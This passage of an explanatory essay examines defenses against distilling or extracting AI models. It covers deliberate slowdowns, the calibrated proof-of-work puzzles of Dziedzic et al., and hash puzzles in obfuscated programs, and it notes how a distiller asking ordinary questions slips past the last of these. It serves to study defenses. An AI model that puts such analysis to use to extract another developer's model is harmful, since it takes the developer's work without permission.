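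Slowness protects the developer only if it deters distillers before it deters customers. A distiller who values a student model at $100 million and needs 2 × 10¹¹ tokens to train it can pay up to $500 per million tokens. A 1,000-fold slowdown would deter this distiller, but the developer would keep only customers who value the model's output at more than $1,000 per million tokens. A distiller who needs a tenth as many tokens can pay up to $5,000 per million. To deter this one, the developer would need a slowdown of more than 5,000-fold and would keep even fewer customers.

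*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic et al., 2022) proposes a more selective defense, in which a user's computer must solve a puzzle before the user can read the model's prediction. The puzzle takes a lot of work to solve but little to check, and it is harder for queries that reveal more about the model, as measured with tools from differential privacy. The researchers report that this increased the computing needed for an attack by up to 100 times, while ordinary users needed at most twice as much.

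An obfuscated program could require a puzzle of this kind without a server. For each prompt x, it could require a number n for which the hash of x and n begins with d zero bits. Finding such a number takes about 2^d attempts, and the program could choose d according to the prompt. But it couldn't make the puzzles harder as a user sent more prompts, because it can't reliably count them. A distiller who asks ordinary programming questions would therefore get the same easy puzzles as any programmer.
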